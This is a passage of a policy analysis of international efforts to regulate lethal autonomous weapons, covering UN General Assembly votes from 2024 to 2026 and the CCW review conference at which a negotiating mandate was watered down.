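The Assembly followed Guterres' suggestion in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The First Committee had approved the draft in November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution provided for informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members and to civil society. According to Human Rights Watch, it contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the consultations "a new forum", though the resolution provided for only two days of them.

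The wording protected the role of the group of experts in Geneva. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) requires the consultations to proceed "in full complementarity with" the group's mandate and to support it. The consultations were meant to improve governments' understanding of the issues, including proposals the group had not discussed in detail. Delegates had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

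The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. After a briefing by the chair of the group of experts, delegates discussed legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical aspects of the weapons, and Costa Rica briefed them on the regional and international conferences. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that at least 96 states took part and that most strongly supported a binding instrument. It adds that delegations without a place in the Geneva group could learn and contribute. Kiribati, a small Pacific island state, submitted statements on three of the topics.

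Reaching Critical Will campaigns for a treaty, but its attendance figure matches the one Stop Killer Robots gives. Turnout was respectable but not impressive. Although the meeting was open to every country, only half of the UN's members attended, far fewer than the 144 states represented in Vienna.

In Marijan's later view, the talks lacked political will rather than knowledge. If she is right, neither a report on governments' views nor a meeting to improve their understanding could do much to change that.

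### Who changed sides

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists every country's vote on the second resolution. Several countries had changed position since the Assembly's vote a year earlier. India went from opposing to abstaining, and Mali from opposing to supporting. Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to supporting. Niger had voted against the 2023 draft in the First Committee. North Korea went from abstaining to opposing, joining Belarus and Russia.

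The new abstentions were more surprising. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine voted for the 2023 draft in the First Committee but abstained in the Assembly in 2024. All six border Russia or Ukraine. Nicaragua also went from supporting to abstaining, and Fiji abstained.

The war in Ukraine probably explains most of this. Governments that fear a Russian attack may not want to limit weapons that could help them resist one. Four of the six, the three Baltic states and Poland, later gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. But Finland, which also gave notice and has a long border with Russia, voted in favour, so proximity to Russia cannot fully explain the votes.

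Of the five countries Marijan had examined, only India changed its vote between 2023 and 2024. China, Israel and Türkiye abstained again, and Russia again voted against. Her analysis held up well for those states, but she did not anticipate that doubts would spread among countries that fear Russia.

### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

The First Committee approved a third draft resolution on 6 November 2025, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Compared with the Assembly's 2024 vote, opposition doubled from three states to six and abstentions fell from 15 to seven, so at least eight of the states that abstained in 2024 either voted differently in 2025 or did not vote.

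In the new resolution, the Assembly called on the CCW's members to work towards completing their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". It set no date for negotiations. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not repeat the New York consultations. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect what the campaign saw as most governments' wish to start negotiating.

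A United Nations transcript of the First Committee shows that the Netherlands presented a separate resolution that autumn on the wider subject of military AI, with 63 states already co-sponsoring it and a proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Austria's draft on autonomous weapons had 30 co-sponsors. Marijan had argued in 2023 that other military uses of AI also deserved attention, but the two subjects were now competing for meeting time.

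A fourth resolution followed in autumn 2026, with 163 votes in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was almost certainly the First Committee vote, because the campaign had published the figure by the end of October and the Assembly had voted on each of the earlier resolutions in December. The committee votes in favour over the four years were 164, 161, 156 and 163. Support was near its ceiling from the start, so the size of the majority is a poor measure of progress.

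The Assembly's voting rules do not explain why it has not opened negotiations on autonomous weapons. In December 2016 it convened the talks on the nuclear weapons ban with only 113 votes in favour, after 123 in the First Committee. Stop Killer Robots told Guterres in May 2024 that more than 115 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which would be a majority even if every other UN member voted against. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so if its opposition kept a negotiating mandate out of the 2024 resolution, the sponsors must have preferred a broad majority for a mild text to a narrower one for a treaty conference.

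They may also have doubted that all 115 would follow them. In September 2025, only 42 states joined a statement in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate from the group of experts' draft. A government can support a treaty in principle for years without wanting to start work on it, or to do so over its allies' objections. In 2023 Marijan emphasised the CCW's inability to make consensus work, but the Assembly does not require consensus and still has not opened negotiations. Her later explanation, a lack of political will, fits the Assembly's record better.

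## Did the 2026 outcome in Geneva bear out her case, and would another forum do better?

The group of experts' mandate ended in 2026, three years after Marijan had called its talks exhausted, and the CCW's members had to decide what should come next. A large majority wanted their November review conference to open treaty negotiations. After a night of bargaining, the members instead gave the group two more years to write a document, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

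### The September text

The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had based the work on a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revised from session to session. At a preparatory meeting the following week, he called the outcome "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

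According to a Japanese news report based on the official documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group agreed to define a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without intervention by its operator. The definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, so it would probably not cover the Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airbases in June 2025.

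The group also listed measures to help armed forces obey the law. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. Governments should guard against biased data and against automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The Red Cross told the conference in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had only restated general principles of existing law. The text lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on those that behave unpredictably, although the second had wide support. France viewed the report more favorably, telling the preparatory meeting that it confirmed the two-tier approach. Both descriptions can be true if the text's prohibitions are already in the law of armed conflict, which is roughly how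 the chair presented them.

Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted to use the remaining text as the basis for negotiating a protocol. The United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, then asked for a multi-year mandate to work out the details. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". All three could accept the September text because it did not settle whether new law was necessary.

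### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States said it preferred a non-binding instrument, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. Nine days later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for negotiations on a new protocol with a one-year deadline. A third, intermediate proposal called for a binding protocol by 2028 and attracted far more support than the one-year plan. The details below come from 日本時事新聞.

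| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of member states | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

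Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also had to drop part of their final declaration, and the final document does not identify the states that objected.

The fullest account of the bargaining is Løvold's (2026) newsletter article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the 2028 protocol. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were bracketed as disputed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room seemed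 to understand as a term.

Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step to win over Russia and the United States. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the group would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

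Some of this is unofficial talk, including a report that the head of Russia's delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A Swissinfo report reposted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. Russia seems to have decided the final wording, though nobody can know whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

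Under the decision, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that spells out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. It will also consider whether that law needs further development, and recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that too. It meets next on 1 March 2027.

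### Ninety-eight states, or more than 120

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Campaigners had for some time claimed more than 120 supporters, but the lower count probably doesn't mean that support fell. The older total covers governments that have backed a treaty in any forum over the years, including some outside the CCW, while the 98 refers to support at this conference.

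Support for starting negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and by the end of the group's session in March 2026 more than 70 had. WILPF, the women's peace league that publishes Reaching Critical Will's reports, attributes the increase partly to a group of African states. The 98 backed a slightly broader position, because a government can want a binding instrument without wanting to base it on that text.

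If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up just over three-quarters of its 128 members. A two-thirds rule like the one in the landmine talks would require 86 votes if every member voted. Under that rule, supporters would have had no reason to give up the word "protocol" on Friday night, let alone "prohibitions".

### Marijan's claims after November

Marijan does not appear to have published a reaction to the conference by early December. The final night in Geneva supports both reasons she gave in 2023 for giving up on the CCW: its consensus rule and Russia's opposition. She did not write then that one or two states could remove the substance of a mandate, but that is close to what happened.

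Her claim that the CCW "has run its course" holds up less well. The group of experts agreed on a substantive text in September, and its new mandate is to write an instrument rather than a list of elements for one. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but told the Associated Press that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

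The step is real but small, because the members left open the nature of the instrument, as they had in 2023. After three years of drafting, they were no closer to deciding whether the rules should be legally binding. The CCW can evidently still produce text, as Marijan recognised when she called it an incubator, but it has not shown that it can turn that text into law.

The conference also complicates her 2025 account of the major powers, in which some of them hid behind Russia's objections. The United States no longer did so in 2026, when it argued in writing against a treaty. On 29 October it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting against a General Assembly draft that urged CCW members to negotiate.

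China fits her description better. It abstained on that draft, and in September it told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the text. China may have been willing to accept more than Marijan expected, or it may have had no need to object while Russia was doing so.

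### A treaty without the states that build the weapons

A forum with majority voting could adopt the prohibitions that were dropped in Geneva. The main objection is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel could stay away, so the treaty would mostly restrain countries that were not building the most advanced weapons. Marijan herself doubts that China would accept such a treaty, which supports the objection.

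Several governments raised it in September. Russia said discussions elsewhere would be "counterproductive". India warned against parallel mandates and rules, and South Korea wanted all the major states in one process. South Africa's position is more awkward for supporters of a new forum, because it wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against taking the subject out of the CCW. Some of the 98 would therefore probably not follow Austria into another forum, at least not immediately.

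Part of the objection applies to the CCW too, because its members can agree to a protocol and then decline to join it. In May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 members were parties to its protocol on blinding laser weapons. The major powers might also agree to a treaty only if the other members removed the rules that made it worth having.

Supporters of a separate treaty reply that stigma would influence governments that never joined, as it seems to have done with cluster munitions. India's statement in September also supports their argument. India asked states to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies", which suggests that it thought stigma could have an effect.

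The 1995 blinding laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it in war. It is probably too late to do the same for autonomous weapons. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, and that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Activists told the Associated Press that use was still limited to a few cases, so a treaty could come before the weapons are common.

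Fear of an enemy can also overcome stigma. The European governments that left the landmine treaty had been bound by the ban for years, and several had presumably destroyed their stocks, but they withdrew when they thought they might need mines. Al-Monitor (2026) also linked their withdrawal to Russian threats. The United States, which never joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Stigma seems to work best on weapons that armies can do without, and Ukraine's and Russia's armies consider drones that resist jamming necessary.

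There may be a route between the CCW's present practice and a separate treaty. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of at least 18 members require a conference on an additional protocol. A single state could then no longer block the start of negotiations, but it might still be able to block the result, because members would probably expect the conference to adopt its text by consensus.

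### The distance from military practice

Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Writing in February 2026, after the poor result of the REAIM summit in Spain, Horowitz warned that UN efforts to regulate these weapons could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

Hiebert gives reasons to take this seriously. In January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to its use of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests and found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Meanwhile, the group of experts meets for ten days a year.

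The best answer to Horowitz is that the governments building these weapons have caused much of the delay. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the United States proposed a timetable that ran to the end of 2029. Delay in a process that those two can block at every step is hardly a reason to reject a faster one. But negotiators who met without the leading armed forces would lose some of the people who know how the weapons work. Horowitz's warning is therefore a stronger argument against leaving the CCW than against a treaty. Negotiators elsewhere could reduce the problem by starting from the September text, which American and Russian officials helped to write.

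Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, argues that states have options between a treaty and nothing. The conference's outcome gives his argument some support. Its members formally endorsed the September elements, so Russia, the United States and the treaty's supporters now share a description of the weapons and a list of precautions, though neither is binding. Switzerland had also told the preparatory meeting that it was open to a mixture of legal and political commitments.

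Yet supporters of a treaty offered almost exactly that mixture on the last night, and it was not enough. The voluntary REAIM summits have also lost American and Chinese support. Blanchard is right that other options exist, but the major powers have not been much more willing to accept them. Although a mild limit is easier to ignore, a government that objects to any limit on its weapons has little other reason to prefer one.

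### Canada and the other middle powers

Marijan proposed that middle powers, above all Canada, follow Austria's example. In her 2023 article for Project Ploughshares, she pointed out that Austria had introduced its General Assembly resolution only after years of study and many consultations with governments and civil society. She thought other middle powers would need political savvy in a field dominated by the great AI powers.

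Canada has moved slowly. It told CCW members in its *General exchange of views* (2019) that the convention was the appropriate forum for addressing autonomous weapons. It still held that view in Vienna in 2024, and its work on the US draft articles and declaration stopped short of a treaty. In October 2025, Global Affairs Canada (2025) expressed concern about "procedural blockages" in the CCW but called the convention a critical instrument and said it was encouraged by the group of experts' progress.

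The tone is more critical than in 2019, but Canada still looked to Geneva for a solution. The *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (July 2026) reported that many people saw the November conference as the CCW's last chance to produce significant constraints, and that more than half of the members now supported negotiations based on the rolling text. Canada was not among the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation that November.

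Other middle powers did much of what Marijan had asked of Canada. Brazil led the 42-state statement in 2025, and Austria, Mexico and the rest of the seven proposed a concrete mandate. They helped make the majority larger and more visible, but could not overcome Russia's opposition. Canada's alliance with the United States cannot fully explain its caution, because Belgium, one of the seven, is also in NATO.
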